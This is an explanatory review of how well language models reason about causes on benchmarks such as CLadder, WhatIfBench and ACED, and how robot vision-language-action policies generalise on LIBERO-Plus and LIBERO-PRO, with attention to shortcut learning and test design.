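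The model might still have been relying on patterns in how the program writes CLadder's questions. Many questions about average effects can be answered by comparing the first two probabilities and checking whether the question says "increase" or "decrease". This method can fail on other questions. Suppose a prompt states that power controls the lamp, and that the power is on in 97% of cases when the lamp is lit and 7% when it is dark. Would lighting the lamp by hand make it more likely that the power is on? Comparing the percentages gives "yes", but the correct answer is "no" because the lamp doesn't control the power. CLadder contains too few questions like this to penalise the shortcut. A random forest, a simple statistical method with no knowledge of causation, learned to answer 87% of questions correctly from features such as the order of the numbers.

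Clarke and colleagues also deleted the graph and the background conditions from the questions, which lowered the accuracy of five leading models by at most 4.2 percentage points. When they deleted all the probabilities, the models still scored well above chance. Clarke and colleagues conclude that the models have most likely learned the program's patterns from copies of CLadder in their training data.

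The evidence for this is mixed. Deleting the graph should barely lower even a sound reasoner's score if the remaining numbers nearly always indicate the right answer. A sound reasoner can also answer some questions without numbers, because in certain graphs one variable cannot affect the other. The questions about what would have happened in a system with no element of chance are more informative. The random forest scored 49% on these, no better than guessing, while GPT-5.5 scored 94%. Reasoning mode also raised GPT-5.5's overall score from 81.4%, which would be surprising if the model were only recognising patterns it had already learned.

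However, GPT-5.2 was very sensitive to irrelevant words. It got one question right every time until the researchers deleted "hard" from "hard-working", after which it was nearly always wrong. GPT-5.2 answered 75% of questions of that type correctly without reasoning mode and 99% with it, so this sensitivity may mainly affect answers given without reasoning.

Clarke and colleagues also report that success on CLadder does not carry over to CounterBench, a similar test with abstract variable names. But every commercial model they tested on CounterBench, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol, scored between 48% and 53%, even though the same models' CLadder scores differ by almost 40 points. Such similar scores may reflect the set-up more than the models, since the prompt demanded a one-word answer. Overall, GPT-5.5 can probably calculate the effects of interventions in small causal models that someone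 has written out for it, but CLadder is a poor measure of how well it does this.

Corr2Cause, another test by Jin and colleagues, requires a model to judge which causal claims follow from a list of correlations, the kind of judgement that Roy and Parbhoo studied. Early language models performed close to chance, according to *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?* (2025). Further training on the test's own questions helped, but only on questions in the same form. *Causal Reasoning in Pieces* (2025) reports that one trained model's F1 score fell from 95 to 55 when researchers reworded the questions, and that GPT-3's fell from 86 to 47 when they renamed the variables. F1 runs from 0 to 100 and penalises both false positives and missed positives. Renaming variables does not change what follows from the correlations, so these models had not learned the intended reasoning. Models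 trained to reason before answering do better on this test.

*CauSim* (Astorga, Kriz and van der Schaar, 2026) removes familiar content by naming variables with meaningless four-letter strings. The language model must give the value of every variable that the causal model determines, not only the one in question, so with ten yes-or-no variables a guess has less than a 0.1% chance of being right. The problems are used mainly for training, and models trained on them outperform larger models from the same family that were not. The calculations can be hard even when the prompt contains all the rules. To answer a counterfactual question, a model has to infer the hidden conditions from what happened, change one variable, and trace the effects through every rule that depends on it.

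### Carrying through a counterfactual premise

Many practical what-if questions come without a causal model or a single correct answer. In *The Illusion of What If*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) collected 220 such questions for a test called WhatIfBench. One example is what would have happened if smartphones had never become popular. Just over half of the questions concern science and technology, and the rest concern history and society or both areas.

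The researchers use GPT-5.4 to score the answers. It first breaks each answer into claims and the causal links between them. The process score is the percentage of these links that the answer clearly states, with cause and effect the right way round. A separate score measures how well the answer meets criteria written for that question, such as keeping to the premise and respecting physical constraints. The final score is the average of the two. GPT-5.5 scored highest at 64.62%, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.11%.

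The process score measures whether an answer states its causal links clearly, not whether those links are true. For example, an answer could gain credit for stating that the tides would be stronger without the moon because nothing would hold the oceans back, although they would in fact be much weaker. The criteria for the question might reveal the mistake, but GPT-5.4 applies those too. The score can also be too low, since human checkers found that about a tenth of the links GPT-5.4 extracted were faulty.

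A good score on WhatIfBench would support the claim that a model can give a coherent causal explanation and stick to an unusual premise, but it would not show that the model's predictions are correct. Among answers with a final score below 60, the most common fault for every model was a missing or unsupported causal step. GPT-5.5 strayed from the premise in 14.5% of its low-scoring answers, compared with 30% to 39% for the other five models.

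*Better Think Thrice* (Lin, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a test that doesn't require knowing the correct answer. A model answers a question, answers again after one premise is changed, and answers a third time after the change is undone. The first and third answers should agree. This can expose a model that loses track of its premises, but a model that ignores both changes would also pass, so the second answer needs checking too. The paper tests only fairly small models, and on school arithmetic problems most of them scored lower for consistency than for accuracy.

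### Models and people as experimenters

*Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (Samiei, Yiu and colleagues, June 2026) compared language models with 102 adults on a version of the blicket detector. Two of four objects were "nexioms", which could switch on a machine. Under one rule either nexiom was enough, and under the other the machine needed both. People and models could test any combination of objects and decide when to stop.

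The rule that requires both nexioms is harder to discover. Someone who tests the objects one at a time will find both nexioms in four tests if either one can activate the machine, but will get no response if the machine needs both. The table shows how often people and models identified both the objects and the rule.

| | Either nexiom is enough | Both nexioms needed |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 94% | 67% |
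| GPT-5 | 100% | 92% |
| GPT-5-mini | 96% | 63% |
| DeepSeek's reasoning model | 100% | 33% |
| o4-mini | 75% | 25% |

Samiei and colleagues conclude that models still lag behind the best human experimenters when the machine needs both nexioms. However, they define the best people as those who got everything right, so no model could have been more accurate. GPT-5 did better than the average adult, and when it succeeded it needed about as many tests (10.4, compared with 11.2). The weaker models had the same difficulty with combined causes that *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) describes in earlier work on language models and adults.

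People's success depended on seeing the results of their own tests. When the machine needed both nexioms, 69% of the adults who experimented freely identified the right objects, compared with 45% of those who watched someone else's experiments. A third group proposed their own tests but saw the results of someone else's, and only 12% of them succeeded.

*Grounding Before Generalizing* (2026) uses puzzles in which the experimenter has to find three solutions by trial. In a 2018 study, people succeeded 65% of the time whether the puzzle had a common cause or a common effect, and needed about 21 attempts on average. GPT-5.2, working from a text description, solved every common-cause puzzle in about 12 attempts, but only 67% of the common-effect puzzles, in about 20 attempts. Adding pictures made most models worse. Anyone claiming that a model matches human experimenters therefore has to specify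 the causal structure and how the model receives its information.

### Repairing a failing system

Real investigations involve more variables and less reliable data. *ACED* (Chen, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) describes a test in which an agent has to repair a production system, such as a greenhouse or data centre, whose output has fallen. A hidden causal model determines the result of every experiment. The agent receives a list of about 25 controls and 26 measurable signals, and has 15 experiments to find a remedy. It can measure 400 units as they currently run, change any combination of controls on a fresh batch of 400, or analyse its results with code. On each turn it sees only the latest result and its notes from the previous turn, but its code can still access the earlier data.

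In one greenhouse, irrigation runs at 12.1 pulses a day instead of the ideal 25.6, which locks up nutrients and damages the leaves. Three treatments relieve the damage without removing its cause, and soil moisture correlates with yield only because both depend on when the crop was planted. Correcting the irrigation raises the weekly yield from about 690 to 1,040 grams per square metre. The names and units are realistic, but the researchers assign causal roles at random, so a model cannot get the answer from knowledge of real greenhouses.

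They score a recommended repair *a* by how much of the possible improvement it achieves:

score(a) = (output after a − output with no repair) / (output after the best repair − output with no repair)

A repair passes if it scores at least 0.9. If yield were the only measure, the greenhouse would have to produce about 690 + 0.9 × 350 = 1,005 grams to pass. "Output" here means the system's true objective, which the agent never sees and which can differ from the outcome reported to it.

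The agent must also give a causal account that names a signal marking the hidden cause, lists the misleading correlates, and states the direction in which each effective control works. The account passes if its average score across these items is at least 0.8. The researchers accept an attempt only if both the repair and the account pass.

Each system has one of nine causal structures. The table shows the percentage of systems that two leading models repaired, leaving aside their accounts.

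| What could mislead the agent | What a working repair needs | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A correlate of the outcome looks like a cause | Changing a setting further upstream | 61 | 53 |
| The records leave out some units in a biased way | Comparing the results of interventions | 56 | 58 |
| A correlation has the opposite sign to the causal effect | Moving a control the seemingly wrong way | 56 | 38 |
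| The cause is hidden, and only one setting affects it | Finding that setting and the right dose | 83 | 65 |
| A control improves the reported outcome but not the true one | Ignoring that control | 78 | 72 |
| Too much of a remedy is as bad as too little | Finding the best dose in between | 72 | 37 |
| Two controls work mainly in combination | Using both | 61 | 3 |
| Two independent causes each explain part of the loss | Correcting both | 6 | 2 |
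| A treatment helps one subgroup and harms another | Treating the right subgroup, and correcting a second cause | 6 | 0 |

GPT-6 Astra made only 18 attempts per structure, so a score of 6% means one success. Claude Opus 5.5 made 60 attempts per structure.

GPT-6 Astra repaired the system and gave an acceptable account in 43% of attempts, GPT-6.1 Sol in 32% and Claude Opus 5.5 in 17%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and every model with downloadable weights scored below 4%. Differences of ten points between single runs mean little, because GPT-6.1 Sol scored 43%, 22% and 31% on the same systems in three runs. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, both released in November 2026, are newer than any of the models tested.

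Models do much better when someone supplies the causal question. In a companion test, agents get up to four turns to collect data and answer a question such as whether one variable affects another. Nine of 17 models answered at least 96% of the simpler questions correctly with at least one version of the software that runs them. GPT-6 Astra's best score was 94%.

In harder tasks, agents had to list causes or choose an action that met conditions such as not harming a protected group. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored up to 90% on these tasks, although it almost never completed a repair. GPT-6 Astra, the best at repairs, scored between 41% and 77%, depending on the software around the model. A model's skill at answering causal questions it is given therefore doesn't reliably predict its skill at deciding what to investigate, and the software may account for part of either score.

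### Repairing without explaining

Chen and colleagues also recorded how far each investigation got. The table gives the percentage of attempts that reached each stage in a model's first run. An effective control is one that acts on the hidden cause.

| Model | Tested an effective control by itself | Also tested it in the helpful direction | Tried a working repair | Recommended a working repair | Also explained it correctly |
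|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 94 | 89 | 50 | 50 | 41 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 91 | 87 | 44 | 50 | 43 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59 | 44 | 39 | 39 | 17 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 67 | 59 | 15 | 15 | 4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57 | 54 | 6 | 2 | 2 |

Agents that tried a working repair recommended it 95% of the time, but across all 12 models only 55% of working repairs included a correct explanation. Most of GPT-6 Astra's working repairs included one, compared with fewer than half of Claude Opus 5.5's.

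An agent that has found the right irrigation setting can answer one what-if question correctly. If it also wrongly believes that soil moisture affects the yield, it will give a wrong answer when the grower asks whether wetter soil would help. On Woodward's view of explanation, that mistake is a gap in its understanding.

The scoring makes the gap look somewhat larger. In a system with one effective control, the account has three items, so an agent that gets only the marker wrong scores 0.67 and fails. But an account can pass without describing how the cause produces its effect. The 55% therefore measures knowledge of a few important facts about the system, with little allowance for error, and not a full explanation of the mechanism.

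*CausaLab* (Yang, Zhang et al., 2026) found a similar gap between prediction and explanation. Agents study records of imaginary crystals, may change properties of one crystal, and then predict the resonance frequency of another. When there were six variables and GPT-5.2 could not experiment, it predicted the frequency correctly in 92% of cases, but its causal graphs had an F1 of only 0.47 (on a scale from 0 to 1). An agent would get this score if the true graph had eight arrows and it proposed nine, of which four were right. When GPT-5.2 could experiment, its accuracy fell to 80% but its F1 rose to 0.80.

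The agent could make good predictions without the right graph because it could see all the other properties of the final crystal. It needed a formula for the frequency, but not an understanding of how the other properties affected one another. That understanding would matter if someone heated the crystal and the heat also changed its conductivity. A tester who looked only at the predictions would have preferred the agent that ran no experiments, even though that agent understood less about how the crystals worked.

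### What a failure shows

An agent may fail to repair a system because it reasons badly about causes, searches badly or loses track of its results. The ACED experiments provide some evidence of all three.

Some models do worse because they lose information from earlier in their investigation. When Chen and colleagues showed GPT-6 Astra the full history of its investigation at every turn, its acceptance rate rose from 41% to 56%. The share of systems that Claude Opus 5.5 repaired rose from 39% to 52%, but its acceptance rate hardly changed, so the full history helped it find repairs but not explain them. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Haiku 5.5 did not benefit.

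Poor search explains many of the GPT-6 models' failures. They tested an effective control in the helpful direction in nearly 90% of attempts, but only about half included a working repair. The failed attempts most often lacked a second control or the right dose. Doubling Claude Opus 5.5's experiments to 30 raised its acceptance rate from 17% to 30%, but a larger budget does not help an agent that stops too early. In CausaLab, agents left about half of their experiments unused, and the failed attempts ended with hypotheses that contradicted the agents' own data. Adding one step in which the agent checked its hypothesis against the data raised accuracy on four-variable systems from 48% to 60%.

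Some results also suggest weak causal reasoning. Claude Opus 5.5 tested an effective control by itself in 59% of attempts, but in the helpful direction in only 44%. In some systems, the records suggest the wrong direction, and an agent that trusts them has taken a shortcut. Even then, a tester can't be sure why the agent tested only the wrong direction, since it may have planned to try the other one and run out of experiments.

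A simple program repaired nearly as many systems as GPT-6 Astra. It ranked all the settings by their correlation with the outcome in one batch of records, tested the top three in both directions, and then searched for the best dose. On the full set of 540 systems, it repaired 52.8%, compared with 36.5% for Claude Opus 5.5. The program had some advantages, such as keeping all its data in memory, but it had no theory of the hidden cause and could not explain its repairs well. A repair rate of about 50% is therefore weak evidence of causal understanding beyond knowing that a certain setting works. The comparison also suggests that Claude Opus 5.5 could have repaired many more systems by searching more methodically.

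The program never repaired a system with two independent causes, and no model did so in more than 6% of attempts. If each cause accounts for half of the loss, correcting one scores 0.5. The agent could notice that output had only partly recovered and look for another cause, but agents rarely recommended correcting both. When a treatment helped one subgroup and harmed another, Claude Opus 5.5 found exactly the right policy for the subgroups in three of 60 attempts, and in all three it left the other cause uncorrected.

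A tester could investigate this failure by giving the agent one of the two corrections, its full history and a fresh set of experiments. If the agent then found the other correction, it had probably stopped too early or run out of experiments the first time. If it still failed, the tester could name the second control and ask only for the right dose. An agent that succeeded with this hint could search for a dose but had not worked out which control to change.

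## What do generalisation tests of robots show?

Many robots now run on a vision-language-action model, a network that takes camera images and a verbal instruction and outputs robot movements. Developers usually start with a vision-language model trained on images and text. They then train it on recordings of people operating robots, and finally on a smaller set of demonstrations of the tasks they care about. This is imitation learning, so the network can learn shortcuts, as the driving network did with its brake light.

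*Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle* (Xu, 2026) describes two common designs. In the first, which includes OpenVLA, the network generates coded movements one at a time, much as a language model generates words. In the second, which includes π0 and π0.5 from the company Physical Intelligence, a separate "action expert" starts from random numbers and refines them in several steps into a short sequence of movements.

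A popular test called LIBERO consists of 40 simulated tasks, such as putting a white mug on a plate. A policy learns from 50 demonstrations of each task and then attempts each task 50 times. *Beyond Which* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports an average success rate of 98.9% for its policy, and nine of the other policies it lists score above 96%. But *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) points out that the test tasks are the same as the training tasks except for barely visible differences in where the objects start. A policy can therefore do well by memorising what to do in each scene.

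### Test conditions as interventions

Researchers test generalisation by changing the scene, the instruction or the robot. Each change is an intervention, and the table shows how a robot that understood its task would respond.

| What the tester changes | What the robot should do |
|---|---|
| The position of the target object | Reach for the new position |
| The object or goal named in the instruction | Carry out the new task |
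| The object's weight or friction | Adjust its grip or its lifting movement |
| The arm's starting pose | Take a different path to the same place |
| The wording of the instruction, but not its meaning | Move as before |
| Lighting, background or image noise | Move as before |
| Irrelevant objects in the scene | Move as before, unless they are in the way |
| The position of the camera | Move as before, although the image is different |

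A robot has to respond to the first four changes and ignore the next three. Moving the camera is a special case because it leaves the task the same but changes where each object appears in the image, so a robot that ignored the move would reach for the wrong place.

Existing taxonomies mostly sort tests by what changes. Gao and colleagues' 2025 taxonomy covers visual, semantic and behavioural generalisation. *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies* (Xing, Luo and colleagues, 2025) cites it and reports that policies trained on large robot datasets show limited generalisation of all three kinds. *Colosseum V2* (Morgan, 2026) divides 19 changes into visual, linguistic, physical and ecological ones.

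These categories can mix changes that call for opposite responses. In Colosseum V2, for instance, the language changes include a paraphrase, an instruction for a different task, random words and no instruction. The robot should move as before when given the paraphrase, but differently when given the instruction for a different task. With random words or no instruction, no movement is obviously correct. An average of the four scores would therefore be a poor measure of whether the robot follows instructions.

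### LIBERO-Plus

*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten policies under seven kinds of change: object layout, camera position, the robot's starting pose, the wording of the instruction, lighting, background and image noise. Policies that succeeded about 95% of the time on ordinary LIBERO tasks fell below 30% after some of these changes. π0's success rate, for example, fell from 94.2% to 15.8% when the camera moved and to 6.6% when the arm started in a different pose. The researchers call the changes modest, though some put the camera twice as far away.

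Most policies coped better with reworded instructions, but this does not show that they understood the words, because they were largely ignoring them. With a blank instruction, OpenVLA-OFT, one of the best policies, did about as well as before on one of LIBERO's four groups of tasks and much worse only on the group with the longest tasks. When the researchers changed the goal, for instance from picking up the alphabet soup to picking up the tomato sauce, success fell almost to zero, and the policies tended to carry out the original task anyway. If each scene in training comes with only one instruction, a policy can work out the task from the image alone.

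Changes to the layout gave a similar result. Several policies did almost as well as before when the researchers added irrelevant objects, but much worse when they moved the target. A single score for layout combines both kinds of change.

Resistance to changes in lighting also had a simple explanation. Some robots have a second camera on the wrist, and lighting affects its close-up view less, so the tests with altered lighting left one of the policy's main sources of information nearly intact. When the researchers blacked out the main camera but not the wrist camera, three policies still succeeded in 43.0% to 67.3% of trials. With both cameras blacked out, success rates were close to zero.

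Fei and colleagues also tested changes in pairs. Suppose a policy succeeds in 90% of ordinary trials, in 60% with a moved camera and in 60% with image noise. If the two changes affected it independently, it would succeed in 0.6 × 0.6 / 0.9 = 40% of trials with both. OpenVLA-OFT consistently did worse than such calculations predict, so testing one change at a time makes a policy look more robust than it is.

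The final benchmark has 10,030 tests, each run once, and *SimpleMemVLA* (2026) gives the number of each kind. Tests that vary the camera, wording, lighting, background or noise make up 6,955 of these, or 69%, and the movements that work in the ordinary scene would still work in all of them. A robot that recognised each task and then replayed a recorded movement could in principle score 69% overall without detecting where anything was.

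### LIBERO-PRO

Zhou and colleagues found that some policies behave as if they were replaying a recording. They moved the target object progressively farther from its usual place and measured how often OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5 succeeded. OpenVLA and π0 never succeeded once the object was more than 0.2 units away, while π0.5 still had some success up to about 0.4 units. Even when the object had moved only slightly, the arm tended to reach for the place where the object had been in training.

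Researchers told a robot to pick up the salad dressing when there was none in the scene. The arm went to the dressing's usual spot and closed its gripper on air. If a can of alphabet soup stood there instead, it picked up the soup. It made nearly the same movements when the instruction was a meaningless string of letters. A robot that could put a bowl on the stove and could turn on the stove failed when told to do one and then the other.

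These tests intervened on causes that should affect the robot's movements, but the movements hardly changed. The policy was using the object's usual position as a shortcut.

### Scores in 2026

Policies have since improved a great deal. π0 scored 53.6% overall on LIBERO-Plus in 2025, while several 2026 policies score between 85% and 90% without training on the altered scenes. Even policies with the same overall score still differ widely in their strengths. *Leap-VLA* (2026) describes a policy designed to send commands to the robot at a high rate. *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Tsagkas, Sochopoulos and colleagues, 2026) describes w²VLA, which has separate modules for where to act and what to do. The table compares the success rates (in per cent) of these two policies with those of OpenVLA-OFT, π0.5 and the policy in the *iFLYTEK-Embodied-Omni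 Technical Report* (2026). The last column also includes reworded instructions and changes of layout.

| Policy | Camera | Starting pose | Lighting | Background | Image noise | All tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 56.4 | 31.9 | 88.7 | 93.3 | 75.8 | 69.6 |
| Leap-VLA | 77.2 | 68.4 | 53.5 | 55.6 | 82.6 | 69.2 |
| w²VLA | 9.8 | 59.9 | 87.0 | 87.5 | 88.1 | 69.7 |
| π0.5 | 72.0 | 76.6 | 96.1 | 95.2 | 86.7 | 84.6 |
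| iFLYTEK-Embodied-Omni | 84.8 | 85.5 | 98.4 | 94.3 | 92.4 | 89.6 |

The first three policies have almost the same overall score, but they would fail under different conditions. OpenVLA-OFT would handle new wallpaper but often fail from a different starting pose. Leap-VLA handles new camera positions fairly well, but a change of lighting nearly halves its chance of success. w²VLA almost always fails when the camera is moved, even though the simulator gave it the objects' positions in this test.

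A method that helps a robot policy handle one kind of change often does little for another. In *Recompose and Refine Latent Reasoning Flows for Vision-Language-Action Models*, Shi, Zhao and colleagues (2026) gave a policy a memory of its earlier successes. Its success rate rose from 80.2% to 88.4% with a moved camera, but only from 36.3% to 36.6% with a new starting pose. *StellaVLA* (2026) reports that showing the policy a demonstration of the task raised success by 23.5 points when the camera changed. When the layout changed, the gain was only 0.1 points, because the positions in the demonstration no longer matched the scene.

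iFLYTEK's policy had the most even scores, which are good evidence that it copes with these particular changes in simulation. It is harder to tell which changes a policy handles worst. *RoboSeed* (2026) describes a policy that scored about 30 points lower on changes to camera and starting pose than on changes to lighting and background, but cautions that some kinds of test are harder than others. Scores also depend on the size of the change. SimpleMemVLA's success rate fell from 90.5% at the easiest of the benchmark's five difficulty levels to 56.3% at the hardest.

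Scores remain lower on LIBERO-PRO, where the changes include moved objects and new goals. Zhang and colleagues' policy reached 88.2% on LIBERO-Plus but 62.2% on LIBERO-PRO. *Semantic Anchoring for Robotic Action Representations* (2026) reports a LIBERO-PRO average of 36.0% for π0 and 40.5% with the paper's training method. The two papers group the changes somewhat differently, so their averages are not directly comparable. *Continuous Reasoning for Vision-Language-Action* (2026) recommends reading the score for each type of change separately, since one policy may be robust to new appearances and another to new positions.

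*Is Success All You Need?* (2026) found that leading policies may still complete a task when conditions change but do so differently or less consistently, so a stable success rate can hide a change in behaviour.

### Competent movements, wrong choices

A robot may fail because it can no longer carry out a movement, or because it carries out the movement correctly on the wrong thing. Chavan, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *What Matters, When?*, separated these possibilities by scoring each stage of a simulated task in which a robot puts an object into a container. In a clean scene, their policy succeeded 99.7% of the time. When they added three other objects of the same colour as the target, it picked the right one in only 39.2% of trials. When it picked the right one, it lifted it 93.8% of the time and then placed it correctly 95.5% of the time. Adding containers of the same shape as the right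 one barely affected picking but cut correct placement to 33.9%. The robot could still pick and place, but it was choosing objects by colour and containers by shape.

On a physical robot arm, the same policy succeeded in 33 of 40 trials without similar objects and containers present, but failed all 40 with them. A modified version, which was trained with pasted-in distractors and also received a picture of the target, succeeded in 25 of 40.

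Tsagkas and colleagues found a comparable failure with actions instead of objects. They taught a small physical robot to rotate a carrot and to move a banana back, then told it to rotate the banana. π0.5 went to the banana but usually moved it back, because that was what it had learned to do with bananas. Over four such pairs of tasks, it scored 95.8% on the combinations it had practised and 38.2% on the swapped ones. w²VLA scored 95.1% and 91.7%. (These are averages of points for choosing the right object, performing the right action and finishing the task, so 38.2% doesn't mean that π0.5 completed over a third of the swapped tasks.)

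Trials on physical robots are slow, and most studies run only a few. Zhang and colleagues ran 20 for each task. Even 20 successes in a row would only show, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate under those conditions was below 14%.

### Where the shortcuts come from

Xing and colleagues looked for the source of such failures in the training data of Open X-Embodiment, a collection of over a million robot recordings from many laboratories. Each laboratory tends to use one room, a few camera positions and a short list of tasks, so its recordings vary little and overlap little with those from other laboratories. A policy can therefore recognise the laboratory from the background and guess the task. When the researchers told three policies trained on this collection to put a spoon on a towel, all three consistently tried to pick up a can of Coke, a task from another part of the data.

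They also analysed the problem mathematically. Suppose that a dataset has two parts of equal size, which share no camera positions and no object positions. Within each part, camera and object positions are independent. The correlation between camera and object across the whole dataset, on a scale from 0 to 1, is then

4 / (C + 4)

where C measures the variety within the parts. It is the sum of four entropies in bits, for the camera positions and the object positions in each part. If each part has only one camera position and one object position, C is 0 and the correlation is 1. With two equally likely positions of each kind in each part, C is 4 and the correlation is 0.5. With eight, it is 0.25.

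The formula slightly overstates the benefit of extra variety, because the camera's position still reveals with certainty which part a recording comes from. Extra variety only makes that information a smaller share of what there is to know about the object's position. The parts have to overlap to remove the correlation altogether. Xing and colleagues prove an upper limit on the correlation that falls to zero when both parts cover the same positions.

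Researchers trained three kinds of policy in simulation on data in which one range of camera positions always went with one set of object positions, then tested them with the pairings swapped. With little variety in the data, the policies did the task that went with the camera position and never the one they were told to do. More variety within each part of the data, or more similarity between the parts, reduced the error and eventually led to some successes. But variety could also do harm. When the researchers increased the number of camera positions from two to ten and gave each task its own position, one policy's success fell to zero, because every camera position now identified a task.

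*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) shows how a shortcut can arise within a single set of demonstrations. A physical robot had to take a book from a shelf, pulling it out horizontally if nothing was on top of it and vertically if another book was. The demonstrations contained equal numbers of both movements, but most of the horizontal ones had a white background. In tests with a white background, the robot often pulled horizontally even when there was a book on top, and that book fell. The robot succeeded in 44% of 25 trials.

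Agia then estimated how much each demonstration had contributed to the robot's successes and failures, and removed the most harmful ones, which were mainly horizontal pulls in front of a white background. After retraining on the rest, the robot succeeded in 84% of trials. A rival method trained a classifier to tell failed attempts from successful ones, but the classifier apparently mistook a correlate of failure, the book on top, for its cause. The robot did fail when there was a book on top, but this was because it was responding to the background.

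The improvement after Agia rebalanced the data is good indirect evidence that the background's colour affected the robot's choice. These tests don't show this directly, because the background stayed white throughout. A tester could check by changing only the background and leaving the books where they were.

### Weight, friction and jammed parts

Neither LIBERO-Plus nor LIBERO-PRO varies an object's weight or friction, or includes a drawer that jams. These causes are often invisible, but they affect which movement will work. *RADAR* (2026), a test for physical robots, varies the scene's appearance, the robot's state and the wording of instructions, but treats surface friction and cable drag as unmodelled disturbances. Colosseum V2 does change some properties of objects.

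LIBERO's training data also give a policy no chance to learn about weight. According to Xu, the simulator gives every object the same density, so weight depends only on size, and a full mug weighs the same as an empty one. Xu made some containers heavier and signalled the change by either mentioning the contents in the instruction or showing them in the image. One white mug, shown full of coffee, went from 16.5 to 186.1 grams.

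Six policies attempted 23 tasks with the original and the heavier objects. Most lifted the heavier objects in much the same way as before and failed more often. Three changed their movements, but in response to the new words or the altered image, not the weight. People lift heavy objects more slowly, but none of the policies did. The test was fair in that the policies had a clue to the change, but nothing in LIBERO had taught them how the clue should affect their lifting.

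Agia tested how a robot handled a hidden change in the weight distribution of a recycling bin. The robot had to tuck the bin under a shelf-like receptacle, and it had seen twice as many demonstrations of sliding the bin as of first picking it up and putting it down nearer the receptacle. Agia then redistributed the weight inside the bin, which made sliding unreliable. The robot always slid the bin and always failed. After Agia removed the demonstrations that had contributed most to these failures, the retrained robot picked the bin up more often, and success rose to between 84% and 88%. The robot had learned to prefer a method that works with either weight distribution, but it had not learned how weight affects sliding.

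Throwing depends even more on such properties. *PhyDEX* (Vo, Hanyu and colleagues, 2026) sets tasks in which a robot arm throws objects to a target and must allow for their mass, centre of mass and friction. Every policy tested succeeded less than 3% of the time overall. In the simplest case, with uniform objects and one fixed target, giving a policy the true physical properties improved its results substantially, so at least some of the failures there happened because the policy lacked this information, not because it couldn't use it.

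### What the remedies change

One remedy is to train on more varied scenes. Fei and colleagues generated over 20,000 extra demonstrations with the kinds of change that LIBERO-Plus tests. A version of OpenVLA-OFT trained on them improved from 55.6% to 92.8% with a moved camera, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% with a new starting pose. In *ZimaBlue* (2026), similar training raised another policy's score for camera changes from 58.1% to 95.4%. Such training extends the range over which these policies work, but because it included the kinds of change in the test, the new scores are no longer evidence of how the policies handle changes they were not trained on.

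Adding data that break a particular correlation may be more efficient. On a physical robot, Xing and colleagues trained π0 with two objects, each filmed by a different camera. When they asked for the object that had been filmed by the other camera, the robot succeeded in only 20% of trials and often went for the wrong object. They then added demonstrations with a third object, filmed by both cameras. Success rose to 75%, and the robot stopped choosing objects by camera, even though each of the first two objects had still been filmed by only one. Generating artificial images of each scene from the other camera's position raised success to 55%. Both remedies break the correlation by intervention, as the technician does by setting the lamp by hand, but someone must first suspect which correlation is misleading the robot.

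However, a robot can learn to ignore irrelevant things and still often fail at its task. Chavan and colleagues compared their modified policy with one that had only been trained on images with pasted-in distractors. The second policy's internal state changed less when distractors appeared, but it kept less information about where the container was. It placed objects correctly 66.3% of the time, compared with 100% for the modified policy.

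Another approach is to have the policy predict how the scene will develop as well as what to do. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports that such a policy had 96.2% success with new starting poses but 60.9% with a moved camera. For the policy in *PLaW-VLA* (2026), the corresponding figures are 73.5% and 41.5%. Learning to predict doesn't by itself force a policy to separate causes from correlates. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) points out that a policy that predicts future images may keep track of the background and the camera position because they help it predict the next image.

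Kim and colleagues therefore trained a policy to predict only the features of the future that stay the same when the camera, lighting or background changes. They tested it on Xing and colleagues' swapped pairings of tasks and camera positions. An ordinary policy never did the task it was told to do, and scored 0.73 on a measure of how often it instead did the task associated with the camera position. The new policy succeeded 58% of the time and scored 0.05 on that measure. Its LIBERO-Plus scores were also unusually even, at 68% to 70% for camera, lighting, background and noise. But it scored only 81.6% on ordinary LIBERO tasks, well below the best policies.

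Separate modules can help prevent a policy from tying an action to the object it was learned with. In w²VLA, one module finds the object named in the command and another represents the action. During training, the researchers also hid part of the visual input half the time so that the policy could not use an object's appearance to choose the action. On one pair of tasks, w²VLA scored 94.4% on swapped combinations of action and object when trained with this masking and 58.3% without it, so the separate modules were not enough by themselves.

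w²VLA did equally well with original and reworded instructions, and for a better reason than OpenVLA-OFT had. A planner turned each instruction into a standard command, such as "rotate" plus "banana", and the policy followed the command. The design also explains why w²VLA failed so badly when the camera moved. It represents where an object is by its place in the image, and it learned which movements go with each place from a single camera position. Tsagkas and colleagues suggest using the object's position in three-dimensional space instead.

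None of these remedies would teach a robot about weight unless weight also varied in its training. The robot would need practice with objects that look alike but weigh different amounts, and some way to tell them apart. A camera can't show whether a closed carton is full, but a robot could find out by lifting it slightly and measuring the force.

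## What do tests of a model's internal workings add?

Two robots may pass all the same tests and still work differently inside. Suppose both choose correctly in each of 1,000 rooms. One uses a meter to work out whether the power is on, while the other recognises each room and has a stored answer for it. Testing them in new rooms would tell them apart, but a tester doesn't usually know which new case to try. Examining the networks could suggest a case. On a model-based account of understanding, the difference would matter even if the robots always made the same choices.

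Examining the robot's internal workings can address two causal questions that people easily confuse: what inside the robot makes it press the button, and whether anything inside it represents what makes the door open. If the robot follows the lamp, an internal state that registers the lit lamp causes it to press the button. A researcher who finds this state has correctly explained the robot's output, but the robot may not represent anything that opens the door.

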